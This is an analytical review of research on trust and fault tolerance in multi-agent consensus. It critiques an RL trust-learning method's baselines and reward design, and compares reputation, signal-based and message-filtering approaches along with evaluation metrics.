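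An agent that ignores everyone keeps its starting value, so $s = 1$ and its expected success is $p$. The oracle's agents copy only from each other, so they also have $s = 1$ and an expected success of $p$. Knowing exactly which agents are faulty therefore gives the same expected success as ignoring everyone. No RLTC policy can do better, because $q$ is at most 1/2 in these experiments and $p$ is at least 0.7.

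Fung and colleagues' main result is hard to interpret because they did not include an isolation baseline, in which agents ignore all their neighbours. Trust-all is a weak baseline because it is fully exposed to every faulty agent. A learner can beat it by identifying the faulty neighbours or by listening less, and RLTC agents did listen much less than the oracle. Comparison with the oracle does not separate these explanations either, because the oracle's expected success is the same as that of isolated agents.

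The line of three agents from the previous section, where A sits between a faulty agent and B, shows how large the effect of listening less can be. The table gives $s$ averaged over 30 rounds and over A and B, and the expected success if each starts right with probability 0.9.

| How A and B trust | Average $s$ | Always wrong | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heed everyone | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Heed each neighbour on the toss of a coin | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
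| A drops the faulty agent after round 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| A drops the faulty agent and B drops A, both after round 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Ignore everyone from the start | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Oracle | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the faulty agent is always wrong, agents that decide by coin toss whether to trust each neighbour, without knowing which one is faulty, succeed nearly twice as often as agents that trust every neighbour (trust-all). An experiment that compares RLTC only with trust-all would count a gain like this as an improvement.

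The table also suggests that one-sided trust is not necessarily a flaw in what the agents learned, since it can let an agent far from the fault provide a correct value to one that is closer. When A drops the faulty agent but A and B continue to heed each other, a wrong value that A copied in the first round can still spread to B. If B drops A while A keeps heeding B, B keeps its starting value and A eventually copies it. Success is then almost as high as the oracle's, even though B is ignoring a reliable neighbour.

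RLTC also starts at a disadvantage to both the oracle and isolation, because every score begins at 1 and an agent can switch only one per round. Take an agent with four faulty neighbours that drops them as fast as the rules allow. It draws from five values in the first round, then from four, three and two. It keeps its own starting value throughout with probability

$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{120}.$$

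If the neighbours always send 0, the agent almost certainly holds a 0 by the time it ignores them all, and no neighbour is left to correct it. On a 16-agent grid where only a quarter of the agents are reliable, a reliable agent in the interior has about a 36% chance that all four of its neighbours are faulty. Even a perfect learner would fail in that position, so part of the gap between RLTC and the oracle comes from the rules rather than from how well the agents learn.

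Isolation would be a poor policy if the goal were for all agents to be right at once. If twelve reliable agents each start right with probability 0.9 and ignore each other, all twelve are right in only 28% of episodes. Twelve oracle agents that can all reach one another agree on a value that is right 90% of the time. The average success rate is 90% in both cases, so communication in this task makes it more likely that all the agents are right at once without making any single agent more likely to be right.

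One reported result does not fit the formula. Fung and colleagues write that starting noise had little effect on any measure for RLTC agents but lowered the success rate of the two baselines. With no faulty agents, though, every value traces back to a reliable agent's starting value, whatever the trust scores are. Expected success is therefore exactly $p$ for all methods, and it should fall from 1 to 0.7 as the noise rises from 0 to 0.3. With faulty agents present, RLTC could offset some of the noise by learning to shield itself better when starting values are less reliable, but that can't explain the fault-free case. Either the remark is a loose summary of the charts or the code gives the agents some information that the written method does not.

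### How much room each fault leaves for improvement

If a trust policy raises $s$ by some amount over full trust, the formula implies that expected success rises by $p$ times that amount when faulty agents are always wrong, but by only $p - 1/2$ times that amount when they flip coins. The same policy therefore gains half as much against coin-flippers when there is no starting noise, and only 29% as much when the noise is 0.3.

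This is because, at a noise of 0.3, expected success can range from 0 to 0.7 when faulty agents are always wrong, but only from 0.5 to 0.7 when they flip coins. Two methods that differ clearly in the first test may therefore be only a few points apart in the second. RLTC still beat trust-all by a statistically significant margin against coin-flippers. This is some evidence that the gain was more than marginal, though with 30 runs per condition even a modest difference can be statistically significant.

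The higher success rates in the supplementary test can therefore be explained without any difference in learning. Coin-flippers raise the floor from 0 to 0.5, so every method except the oracle succeeds more often against them, even if its trust scores are the same.

### The fault model changes the reward

The kind of fault also affects what agents can learn, through the reward. The following points are inferred from Fung and colleagues' definition of the reward, and the code may differ from it.

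An agent earns +1 only if all its neighbours hold the right value, and a neighbour that always sends 0 never does. An agent with such a neighbour therefore receives −1 in every round of every episode, however it uses its trust scores, so ignoring that neighbour earns it no more than heeding it. Reward can vary only for agents with no faulty neighbours. If the code matches the paper, no agent could have learned to ignore a neighbour for always sending 0.

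The next table gives the expected share of reliable agents on a 16-agent grid that can ever earn +1, and so have something to learn from, assuming the grid does not wrap around.

| Reliable agents in the group | Faulty agents always send 0 | Faulty agents flip coins |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 37% | 100% |
| 50% | 9% | 100% |
| 25% | 1% | 100% |

When half of the group is faulty, more than 90% of reliable agents always receive a reward of −1 during training. On a 100-agent grid with 75% of agents reliable, the share that can earn +1 is 35%, nearly the same as on the smaller grid. This fits the finding that performance did not depend on grid size.

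RLTC could still beat trust-all under these conditions in two ways. First, agents beside a faulty neighbour could end up trusting fewer neighbours by chance. If their tables start at zero, each reward of −1 lowers the entry for the action just taken, so less-tried actions look better and the agents keep switching scores. When training ends, the action with the highest estimate in each situation is close to arbitrary. Suppose an agent has two neighbours and each of its three actions is equally likely to have the highest estimate in each situation. If it then chose actions by these estimates, it would heed about two-thirds of its neighbours on average over a long episode. This would do less harm than full trust, even though the agent has not learned which neighbour is faulty.

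The second way involves agents with no faulty neighbours, whose reward does vary. They can learn to ignore reliable neighbours that tend to pass on zeros, as B protects itself by dropping A in the three-agent line.

An agent with $m$ coin-flipping neighbours can earn +1 only in rounds when all of them hold 1, which is half of all rounds with one such neighbour and one round in 16 with four. The reward is noisier than without faults, but it still depends on the agent's choices. In the coin-flip test, faulty agents were right half the time, which made success easier, and most of the reliable agents also received a reward they could learn from. Comparing the two success rates cannot show how much each of these changes contributed to the difference.

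This reward may favour the wrong behaviour, depending on its timing. Suppose an agent's only neighbour is a coin-flipper. If the agent ignores the neighbour, it is right with probability $p$ and earns +1 in a share $p/2$ of rounds. If it trusts the neighbour, it copies the neighbour's value half the time and in the long run is right only half the time. Now suppose the reward depends on the same value that the coin-flipper has just sent. Then in every round where +1 is possible, the neighbour has just sent the right answer, and an agent that copies it is right. The trusting agent is therefore right in three-quarters of those rounds and earns +1 in 3/8 (0.375) of all rounds. At a starting noise of 0.3, $p$ is 0.7, so an agent that ignores the neighbour earns +1 in only 0.35 of rounds. The reward would then favour trusting the coin-flipper, even though doing so lowers the agent's chance of being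 right from 0.7 to 0.5.

This effect disappears if the coin-flipper draws its next value before the agents receive their rewards. Heeding the coin-flipper would then earn +1 in a quarter of rounds, and ignoring it would be better at every noise level in the experiment. The published pseudocode covers the reliable agents' steps but does not specify when the faulty agents redraw.

A small change to the reward would also affect what agents learn under fixed faults. If the reward counted only the neighbours an agent currently heeds, the agent could earn +1 only by dropping any neighbour that always sends 0, so it would have a strong reason to learn to do so. But it could also drop every neighbour and be judged on its own value alone, which would encourage isolation. Counting only reliable neighbours would avoid both problems, but the experimenter would have to use knowledge during training that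 the agents do not have.

### Same positions, same faults

Fung and colleagues kept the faulty agents in the same positions throughout each run, including training and evaluation. Since a trained agent follows a fixed sequence of switches, a successful policy may depend entirely on those positions. If a faulty agent swapped places with a reliable one after training, its old neighbours would keep ignoring the reliable agent now in its place, and its new neighbours would keep listening to the faulty one. The experiment measures how well agents adapt to one arrangement over 20,000 episodes. This is a reasonable model of a permanent defect in a fixed network, but it provides little evidence about faults that appear during operation.

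Also, no group in the experiment was trained on one kind of fault and evaluated on the other. For RLTC, part of the result can be worked out without a simulation. A trained group's trust scores do not depend on messages, so replacing constant zeros with coin flips after training would change only $q$ and leave $s$ the same. For a group with $p = 0.9$ and, to use invented numbers, a success rate of 0.60 against agents that always send 0, $s$ is $0.60/0.9$, or two-thirds. Its expected success rate against coin-flippers in the same positions is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 2/3$, or about 0.77.

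The same conversion could separate the two effects of the fault model that the published comparison mixes together. If a second group trained against coin-flippers and scored 0.70, its $s$ would be $(0.70 - 0.5)/0.4$, or one half. It would have learned a worse policy than the first group, which scored 0.60, and its higher score would come from the milder fault. Anyone with the success rates for both fault models could do this calculation for every condition in the study that included faulty agents and find out which kind of fault made agents learn better protection.

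It is hard to predict which way the result would go. Faulty agents that output random bits give more agents a usable reward, but that reward is noisier and may favour listening to the faulty agents. When faulty agents always output zero, most of their neighbours have nothing to learn from, though arbitrary switching would still give them some protection.

### Related and later work

Hou, Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning Based Multi-Agent Resilient Control*, a year before Fung and colleagues released their paper. Like Fung and colleagues, they tested their approach with both constant and random faulty agents. Their agents learn a graded weight for each neighbour, whereas RLTC agents learn a 0 or a 1. They developed two versions: one trains a deep neural network for each agent, and a simpler one, called Q-consensus, adjusts the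 weights by a rule based on Q-learning.

*Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) describes learning methods that base rewards on the differences between agents' states and use them to estimate each neighbour's credibility over time. These rewards depend on what neighbours send and don't require anyone to know the right answer. An agent can therefore learn something about a particular faulty neighbour, whereas RLTC's reward covers the whole neighbourhood at once.

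Agents that judge neighbours by their record can react when a fault appears or moves, but this also gives a faulty agent a way to look trustworthy. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (2024) points out that an agent that misbehaves only some of the time can defeat a fixed threshold on accumulated trust, and that random attacks can sometimes do more damage than constant ones. Fung and colleagues found that random output had the milder effect. The two findings are compatible because an RLTC agent keeps no record of its neighbours' messages, so being right half the time earns a random-output agent no trust and only reduces its effect on the average. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between each neighbour and the most trusted one, and proves that agents eventually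 stop misclassifying their neighbours.

Fung and colleagues suggest adding the history of interactions to RLTC, letting agents recommend trust scores to each other, and testing other failure models, other networks and majority voting. A majority rule would change the analysis above considerably, because right values could then spread more easily than wrong ones, and listening to reliable neighbours would raise an agent's own chance of being right. Isolation would then no longer match the oracle, and learning whom to trust could raise the success rate.

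Trust can also be added after training. *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, a 2025 study of drone swarms, adds a trust mechanism to policies that are already trained. Each drone uses it during the mission to filter the information it receives, without retraining or examples of attacks. The mechanism is therefore not tied to the faults present in training, but the designer still has to decide what counts as suspicious, and a rule that catches a frozen reading may miss a random one.

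## Which faulty agents are easier to recognise?

Unlike an RLTC agent, an agent that records messages can judge a neighbour by what it sends. How quickly the agent recognises a faulty neighbour depends on the fault and on what the agent can check the messages against.

### When the agent later learns the truth

Suppose a neighbour sends a 0 or a 1 in each round, and the agent later learns the right answer. The agent compares two explanations of the record. Either the neighbour is reliable, which here means right 90% of the time, or it has some particular fault. Bayes' rule tells the agent how to update the odds after each message:

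$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{message if faulty})}{P(\text{message if reliable})}.$$

An always-wrong neighbour sends a wrong message with probability 1, and a reliable one does so with probability 0.1, so each wrong message multiplies the odds that a neighbour is faulty by 10. If the odds start even, they reach 100 to 1 after two wrong messages.

A coin-flipper takes longer to recognise because half of its messages, on average, count in its favour. A wrong message multiplies the odds that it is faulty by 0.5/0.1, or 5, but a right one multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. On a logarithmic scale, the average gain per message is $\tfrac12\ln 5 + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac59 \approx 0.51$. Odds of 100 to 1 require $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$, so it takes about nine messages on average. After nine messages, the odds are above 100 to 1 in only half of cases, and in about 9% they still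 favour the neighbour being reliable.

The next table applies the same calculation to other faults, for an agent that knows which fault it is looking for.

| Neighbour's behaviour | Messages needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Wrong every time | 2 |
| Always sends 0, right answer 0 or 1 equally often | About 4 |
| Flips a coin | About 9 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | About 30 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | About 104 |

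A neighbour that always sends 0 and one that sends 0 or 1 at random are both wrong half the time, but the agent recognises the first in fewer than half as many messages because that neighbour is wrong exactly when the answer is 1. An agent that only counts errors misses this pattern and needs about nine messages in both cases.

The kind of fault matters more than the starting odds that a neighbour is faulty. If only one neighbour in ten is faulty, the odds start at 1 to 9, and an always-wrong neighbour can be recognised after three messages instead of two. A contrarian is also easy to recognise as long as most of the group is right, because it then behaves much like an always-wrong agent.

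### What a faulty neighbour's messages are worth

Once an agent has recognised a faulty neighbour, the obvious response is to ignore it. This is sometimes a waste. Information theory measures how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty, in bits. If 0 and 1 are equally likely to be right, and a sender has the same error rate $e$ for both, each of its messages conveys $1 - H(e)$ bits to a receiver that knows $e$, where

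$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

$H(e)$ is the uncertainty that remains about whether the message is right. It is 0 when $e$ is 0 or 1, and peaks at 1 when $e$ is 1/2. A perfect sender therefore conveys one bit per message, a sender that is right 90% of the time conveys 0.53 bits, and a sender that flips a coin conveys nothing. A sender that is always wrong also conveys one bit once the receiver recognises it, because the receiver can invert its messages.

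A neighbour that always sends 0 gives no information about the right answer when that answer varies. But while the right answer stays at 1, the neighbour looks the same as one that is always wrong. An agent that inverts its messages will be right until the answer changes to 0, and then wrong for as long as it stays 0. The agent therefore needs to see a neighbour fail under both answers before inverting its messages.

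Most trust methods discard this information anyway, because a trust score between 0 and 1 can reduce a neighbour's influence to zero but cannot reverse it.

### When the truth stays hidden

In many tasks, agents exchange messages to find a right answer that nobody has given them. An agent can then check a neighbour's messages only against that neighbour's earlier messages or against what others send.

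If the right answer stays at 1 and a reliable neighbour is right 90% of the time, independently in each round, its message changes from one round to the next 18% of the time. A coin-flipper's message changes half the time, and a fixed sender's never does. A test for erratic behaviour would therefore catch the coin-flipper but rate the fixed sender as less erratic than the reliable neighbour. In a group that is supposed to agree on one value, a fixed sender looks like an agent that has already settled on its answer.

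If the right answer changes at random every round, the result is reversed. Reliable neighbours change their messages half the time, like the coin-flipper, so the fixed sender is easier to recognise.

The second comparison has a different weakness. Suppose the right answer is again always 1, and an agent records how often each of its five neighbours agrees with the majority of the five.

| Faulty neighbours | Faulty ones agree with the majority | Reliable ones agree with the majority |
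|---|---|---|
| One, always sends 0 | 5% | 90% |
| One, flips a coin | 52% | 90% |
| Three, always send 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Three, flip coins | 65% | 81% |

A single fixed sender is easier to spot than a single coin-flipper. Three fixed senders form a permanent majority, so the agent would conclude that the two reliable neighbours are faulty. Three coin-flippers also outnumber the reliable neighbours, but they still score lower than them because all three send 0 in only one round in eight. The number of faulty neighbours the comparison can tolerate therefore depends on whether they agree with each other.

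A longer record doesn't solve this problem. The messages from three fixed senders and two reliable neighbours fit another explanation equally well, in which the right answer is 0, the three are always right and the two are wrong 90% of the time. To choose between these explanations, the agent has to assume something it cannot learn from the messages, usually that most of its neighbours are reliable.

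Richer messages contain more information to compare. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) compares two simple tests with a method that checks each message against those of other agents. One simple test accepts any message whose magnitude is below a threshold, and the other checks whether each message is plausible on its own. An agent that always sends the same value within the normal range would pass both simple tests every time, so only a comparison between agents could expose it.

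### Faults that come and go

A fault that starts late or comes and goes is harder to recognise from an average over a long record than one that is present all the time. If a neighbour was right in 900 of its first 1,000 messages and is wrong in every message after that, its average takes another 800 messages to fall to 50%. A neighbour that is always wrong for a fifth of the time, and right 90% of the time otherwise, has a long-run average of 72%, so an agent that ignores only neighbours below 50% will never ignore it.

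Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and by making honest sales first. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

Jøsang and Ismail's own system is one of the origins of trust scores in multi-agent systems. The trust signal is feedback after each transaction, so the agent learns the outcome. With $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, the score is

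$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The score is the mean of a beta distribution over the partner's true probability of a good outcome, given the partner's record. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 0.8, and a partner with no record starts at 0.5.

Jøsang and Ismail handle partners that change their behaviour by multiplying the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight of the record levels off at the equivalent of ten outcomes. The score of the neighbour that was right 90% of the time and then broke down now falls below one half after about six wrong messages, compared with about 800 without forgetting.

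But a score that gives little weight to old messages also recovers quickly after a fault. After a long perfect record, a neighbour could repeat a cycle of five wrong messages and twelve right ones indefinitely, and with a factor of 0.9 its score would never fall below one half. A smaller factor would bring the score below that level, but it would also lower the scores of reliable neighbours more sharply after short runs of bad luck. The best factor depends on how long faults last, which the designer may not know.

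*Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) introduced TRAVOS for software agents that trade services. TRAVOS starts from the same beta estimate and adds a measure of confidence, which is the probability, given the record, that the partner's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. Random behaviour is harder to estimate by this measure too. With a margin of 0.1, ten failures in a row give a confidence of 89%, while five successes and five failures give only 51%. For a partner that succeeds half the time, it takes about 60 interactions to reach 89%.

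When a TRAVOS agent has too little confidence in its own assessment of a partner, it asks other agents. These advisers may be mistaken or dishonest, so it compares their past opinions with what later happened and gives less weight to those with a poor record. This works even if most advisers are unreliable, as long as the agent finds out the outcomes. Some other methods discard opinions that differ from most of the others, which assumes that bad advisers are a minority and fails when several of them agree on a false report.

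TRAVOS assumes that each partner has a fixed probability of success, which suits a coin-flipper well. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that beta models in general make this assumption, which excludes intermittent faults. To combine reports from different agents, TRAVOS also assumes that a partner treats everyone alike, which excludes agents that send different values to different neighbours.

### Evidence from the radio signal

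*Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* and *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* handle intermittent faults using evidence from outside the messages. For each transmission, the receiver derives a trust observation, a number between 0 and 1, from physical properties of the signal. If a robot claims to be in the north but its signal arrives from the south, the observation tends to be low. Single observations are noisy, so each agent adds them up for every neighbour. The agent doesn't need to know the right answer or have a reliable majority.

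The simulations in the 2025 paper show why a fixed threshold fails. Observations in them average 0.7 for an honest transmission and 0.3 for an attack, so a neighbour that attacks in a share $p$ of rounds averages $0.7 - 0.4p$. If the agent ignores only neighbours whose average is below 0.5, it will not ignore one that attacks less than half the time.

Both papers instead have the agent compare each neighbour with the most trusted one and keep those whose totals are within a certain margin of the highest. In the 2025 paper, the margin after $t$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{t\ln t}$, which is faster than chance differences between two reliable neighbours grow. The expected gap between a reliable neighbour and an attacker grows faster still, as $0.4pt$, so an attacker with a steady rate eventually falls outside the margin.

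Less frequent attacks take much longer to detect. With the simulated values, the expected gap exceeds the margin after about 18 rounds if the neighbour attacks every time, but only after about 120 if it attacks half the time.

The simulations fit this estimate. They included 20 reliable agents and 30 attackers, with results averaged over 100 runs. Agents recognised constant attackers by about round 20 and took longer to recognise those that attacked half the time. The reliable agents only began to combine values in round 25, by which time they had excluded most of the constant attackers. Attackers that stayed undetected for longer pulled the group further from the value it would otherwise have reached. In every scenario the reliable agents still came close to agreeing with one another by round 200.

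The proof of eventual detection covers attackers that become less active over time, provided their attack rate falls more slowly than about $1/\sqrt{t}$. An attacker that slows down faster may escape detection. In one simulated scenario, attackers became less active the more they had attacked. Their guaranteed attack rate was about half of what the proof requires for these trust values, and the agents detected them more slowly as time went on.

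The 2024 paper separates how often a fault is visible from how often it does harm. Its simulations had 10 reliable agents and 15 faulty ones. In one version, the faulty agents always sent an extreme value, but their signals looked suspicious with probability $p$. In the other, they sent the extreme value with probability $p$, looked suspicious only when they did so, and otherwise behaved normally. At $p = 0.2$ the first version did more damage, because the reliable agents were slow to recognise the faulty ones and received extreme values throughout. At $p = 0.8$ the reliable agents recognised the faulty ones quickly, and most of the remaining error came from reliable neighbours they had wrongly excluded.

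In both papers, the simulated attackers varied when they attacked but always sent an extreme value. The researchers did not test random values. Since the method ignores the content of messages, recognising a sender of random values should take just as long as recognising a sender of extreme ones, if the signals look equally suspicious. Random values would probably do less damage before the sender is recognised, because they partly cancel out.

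The method also misses a common kind of fault because it ignores the content of the signals. A node with a broken thermometer and a working radio sends wrong temperatures from where it claims to be, so its signals look as trustworthy as those of a reliable neighbour. The method can only catch errors that conflict with the physical evidence, such as a false position.

### A filter for drone messages

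The drone study, *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, trains a filter to recognise normal message content. The researchers recorded 100 episodes in which three drones flew in a V formation with perfect communication. They used these data to fit a local outlier factor, a method that flags a point if it lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. The filter considers how much a message differs from the previous one and from those of the other drones, whether the reported movement matches the reported speed, and whether it fits the formation. The researchers set the filter's sensitivity to flag the most unusual 5% of the normal data.

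When the filter flags a message as unreliable, it replaces the message with an average of recent observations. The researchers tested it against frozen messages (which repeat the last known value), a constant offset, and random noise that was added to the true value rather than replacing it.

| Fault | Reduction in formation error |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.5% |
| Constant offset | 6.8% |
| Frozen messages | 3.8% |

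The researchers attribute the weak result for frozen messages to the difficulty of detecting them, and these messages were the hardest for many versions of the filter to detect. If the swarm's state changes slowly, an outdated message still looks normal. A fixed sender is hard to detect for the same reason when the group has settled on a value.

The detection scores suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The study measures detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad messages that the filter catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The version used in the flight tests averaged 0.999 across all types of fault, including freezing, yet it reduced the formation error by only 6.8% overall. The substitute message is probably a bigger limitation than detection. An average of recent observations smooths out noise well, but it lags behind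 a moving drone, so it is a poor replacement for a message that has stopped changing.

Most of the filter's performance came from comparing each message with the previous one. This method had an F1 score of 0.997 when used alone, against 0.623 when the filter only compared drones with each other. The filter is therefore well suited to faults that begin with a sudden jump or produce erratic values. An error that grows slightly with each message might pass unnoticed. The researchers did not test this kind of error or attackers that imitate normal flight, and they assumed that normal behaviour stays the same throughout a mission.

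## Which success measures show the difference?

A method can do much better on one measure than on another. The drone filter, for example, recognised almost every bad message but reduced the formation error by only about 7%. The table lists eight ways to score a group with faulty members.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of reliable agents that hold the right value | Whether they are right at the same time |
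| Group agreement | Whether all reliable agents hold one value, or the right one | How close a divided group came |
| Local agreement | Whether an agent and its neighbours hold one value, or the right one | Divisions between distant parts of the network |
| Time to decision | Rounds until the group settles | Whether the decision is right |
| Decision outcome | Share of runs that end right, wrong or undecided | How quickly the group decided |
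| Task return | Total reward in an episode | Who earned the reward, and when it fell |
| Worst case | Lowest score over a set of faults | Typical performance, and faults outside the set |
| Recovery | Performance after a disturbance, relative to an undisturbed group | How good the undisturbed group was |

### Right individually or right together

Isolation and the oracle baseline have the same average success rate, but they differ in how often every agent is right. With twelve connected agents that each start right with probability 0.9, all twelve are right in only 28% of episodes under isolation, compared with 90% of episodes in the long run under the oracle baseline.

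The oracle's other episodes end with all twelve agents wrong, which happens to isolated agents about once in a trillion episodes. Robots that must lift a load together need the oracle's pattern, but isolation is better for a set of alarms if only one has to work. The standard deviation of the success rate across episodes distinguishes the two groups, at 0.09 for isolated agents and 0.30 for the oracle.

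Group agreement also depends on where the faulty agents are. When the faulty agent is at the end of the three-agent line, A and B are eventually both right in 90% of the oracle's episodes. When it is between them, they have no reliable link, and the figure falls to 81%. A trust method's group agreement should therefore be compared with the oracle's for the same placement.

Fung and colleagues reward agents for agreeing with their neighbours on the right value, which an agent cannot do if one neighbour always sends 0. Counting only reliable neighbours solves that problem, but the group can still be split even when local agreement is high. For example, if twelve agents form a line and the first six hold 1 while the last six hold 0, ten of them agree with all their neighbours.

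The definition of a right decision also matters. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that had to agree on a number. They call a consensus valid if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them proposed it at the start. This suits their game, in which no number is better than another. It would be too lenient for the consensus grid. In 72% of episodes there, at least one of twelve reliable agents starts with the wrong value, so agreement on that value would count as valid.

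### Wrong decisions, late decisions and no decision

Suppose a group decides correctly in 40 of 100 runs. Its success rate is 40% whether it chooses wrongly in the other 60 runs or reaches no decision in them. If the experimenter counts only the runs that reached a decision, accuracy is 40% in the first case and 100% in the second. The robot swarms described earlier usually chose the wrong site with zealots present and deadlocked with random robots present, so a test that counts both outcomes as the same failure can miss the main difference between fixed and random outputs.

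Berdoz and colleagues record valid, invalid and missing consensus separately. Malicious agents mostly prevented a decision and rarely led the group to an invalid one. The voting rule may have contributed to this. The simulation stops when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. With eight honest agents and three or four malicious ones, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop for the vote to pass if the malicious ones never do.

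Time to decision can be misleading without the outcome. On the line of three agents, if A and B start with the correct value beside an agent that always sends the wrong one, they settle on the wrong value after 7.5 rounds on average, so a short decision time here is a sign of failure. They never settle beside a coin-flipper, but the experimenter may think they have. If ten consecutive rounds of unchanged agreement count as a decision, about one in five of their temporary agreements lasts long enough to be counted.

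Runs that never reach a decision also distort the average decision time when they are left out. If 5 of 25 runs decide after 10 rounds and the other 20 reach the time limit, the average over the decided runs is 10 rounds, so the group looks faster than one that decides after 15 rounds every time. It is better to plot, for each round, the share of runs that have decided correctly and the share that have decided wrongly.

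Such a plot also shows speed and the final result separately, which an average over all 30 rounds cannot do. A group with a success rate of 0.9 for ten rounds and 0.3 for the next twenty has the same average, 0.5, as a group that stays at 0.5 throughout.

### Comparing scores under different faults

Even a group that trusts everyone succeeds more often against coin-flippers than against fixed-output agents, so raw success rates can't show whether a trust method works better against one fault than the other. The table uses the copying formula, $q + (p-q)s$, with $p = 0.9$, and assumes that trust-all keeps $s$ at 0.16 while a trust method keeps it at 0.6.

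| | Always wrong | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-all | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Trust method | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Oracle | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gain over trust-all | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Gain as a share of the gap between trust-all and oracle | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The trust method protects the group equally well in both cases, but its raw gain is more than twice as large against always-wrong agents. Dividing by the gap between the baselines removes the difference:

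$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{trust-all}}{\text{oracle} - \text{trust-all}} = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{trust-all}}}{1 - s_{\text{trust-all}}}.$$

The factor $p-q$, which contains the effect of the fault's error rate, appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

This exact equality depends on the copying model. Under a majority rule, success can stay high until the number of faulty agents passes a limit and then drop sharply, so the same trust scores could give different rescaled results under the two faults. Rescaling also doesn't show how a method protects agents. Isolated agents score 1 on this scale because their expected success equals the oracle's, so a report should also list the isolation baseline.

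Dividing by a small gap also magnifies random error. In the example, an error of 0.02 in the trust method's success rate becomes about 0.03 on the rescaled measure under always-wrong faults and 0.06 under coin flips. A report should therefore give the raw scores too.

Rescaling returns against fixed baselines preserves the size of the difference between methods, which other ways of rescaling can hide. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends setting the lowest return among the compared algorithms to 0 and the highest to 1. If the comparison contains only a trust method and trust-all, the better one scores 1 and the other 0, whether they differ by 40 points or by one.

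Another measure is the fraction of its original performance that a group keeps. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022) calls a group $C_K$-resilient if it keeps at least a fraction $C_K$ of its original performance after any change of size up to $K$. In a fault test, $K$ could be the number of faulty agents. But the fraction kept still depends on the fault's error rate. The group in the example has a success rate of 0.9 without faults, and trust-all keeps 16% of that rate under always-wrong faults and 63% under coin flips.

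Keren and colleagues point out that a group that does nothing useful can score highly on this measure because it has little performance to lose. They recommend reporting the original performance too, and their experiment with simulated taxis shows why. They changed the taxis' environment, for example by blocking roads. After the largest changes, taxis that sent messages chosen to influence each other kept 38% of an original return of 149, while taxis that broadcast their most surprising experiences kept 35% of 221. Multiplying the averages suggests that the second group still had the higher return after the change, about 77 against 57, despite keeping a slightly smaller fraction. The difference between 38% and 35% could also be chance, since there were eight repetitions and both fractions had a standard deviation of 0.13.

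### What trust accuracy measures

Fung and colleagues use trust accuracy to measure whether agents have learned which neighbours are faulty, which success rates don't show. Trust accuracy is the share of an agent's trust scores that are correct, meaning 1 for a reliable neighbour and 0 for a faulty one.

Suppose an agent heeds a share $u$ of its neighbours without telling them apart, and a share $f$ of them is reliable. It correctly heeds a share $fu$ of its neighbours and correctly ignores a share $(1-f)(1-u)$, so its expected accuracy is

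$$fu + (1-f)(1-u).$$

The agent's accuracy changes with $f$ even though the agent has learned nothing. If it listens to fewer than half of its neighbours, its accuracy falls as the group becomes more reliable. When half of its neighbours are reliable, its accuracy is 50% for any value of $u$.

The formula may explain a pattern in the RLTC results. Trust accuracy fell as the share of reliable agents rose to 75%, then increased between 75% and 100%. Fung and colleagues ran extra experiments in the upper range, found a generally smooth increase and called it an interesting emergent property. RLTC agents also listened to more neighbours as the share of reliable agents rose, and this alone can make accuracy fall and then rise. The next table uses invented trust rates to show how.

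| Reliable neighbours | Neighbours heeded, without telling them apart | Trust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 75% | 35% | 43% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Trust accuracy can also rank groups in the wrong order. When 75% of neighbours are reliable, agents that trust every neighbour are 75% accurate. Agents that ignore every faulty neighbour and half of the reliable ones are 62.5% accurate, although no faulty value reaches them.

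Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting two separate rates, the share of reliable neighbours that agents heed and the share of faulty neighbours that they heed. If agents cannot tell reliable neighbours from faulty ones, the expected rates are equal at any $f$. Trust-all scores 100% on both, while the protected agents in the last example score 50% for reliable neighbours and 0% for faulty ones. The rate for faulty neighbours will be noisy on small grids. With 16 agents, four of them faulty, reliable agents have only about ten scores for faulty neighbours in each run, so researchers need to combine many runs.

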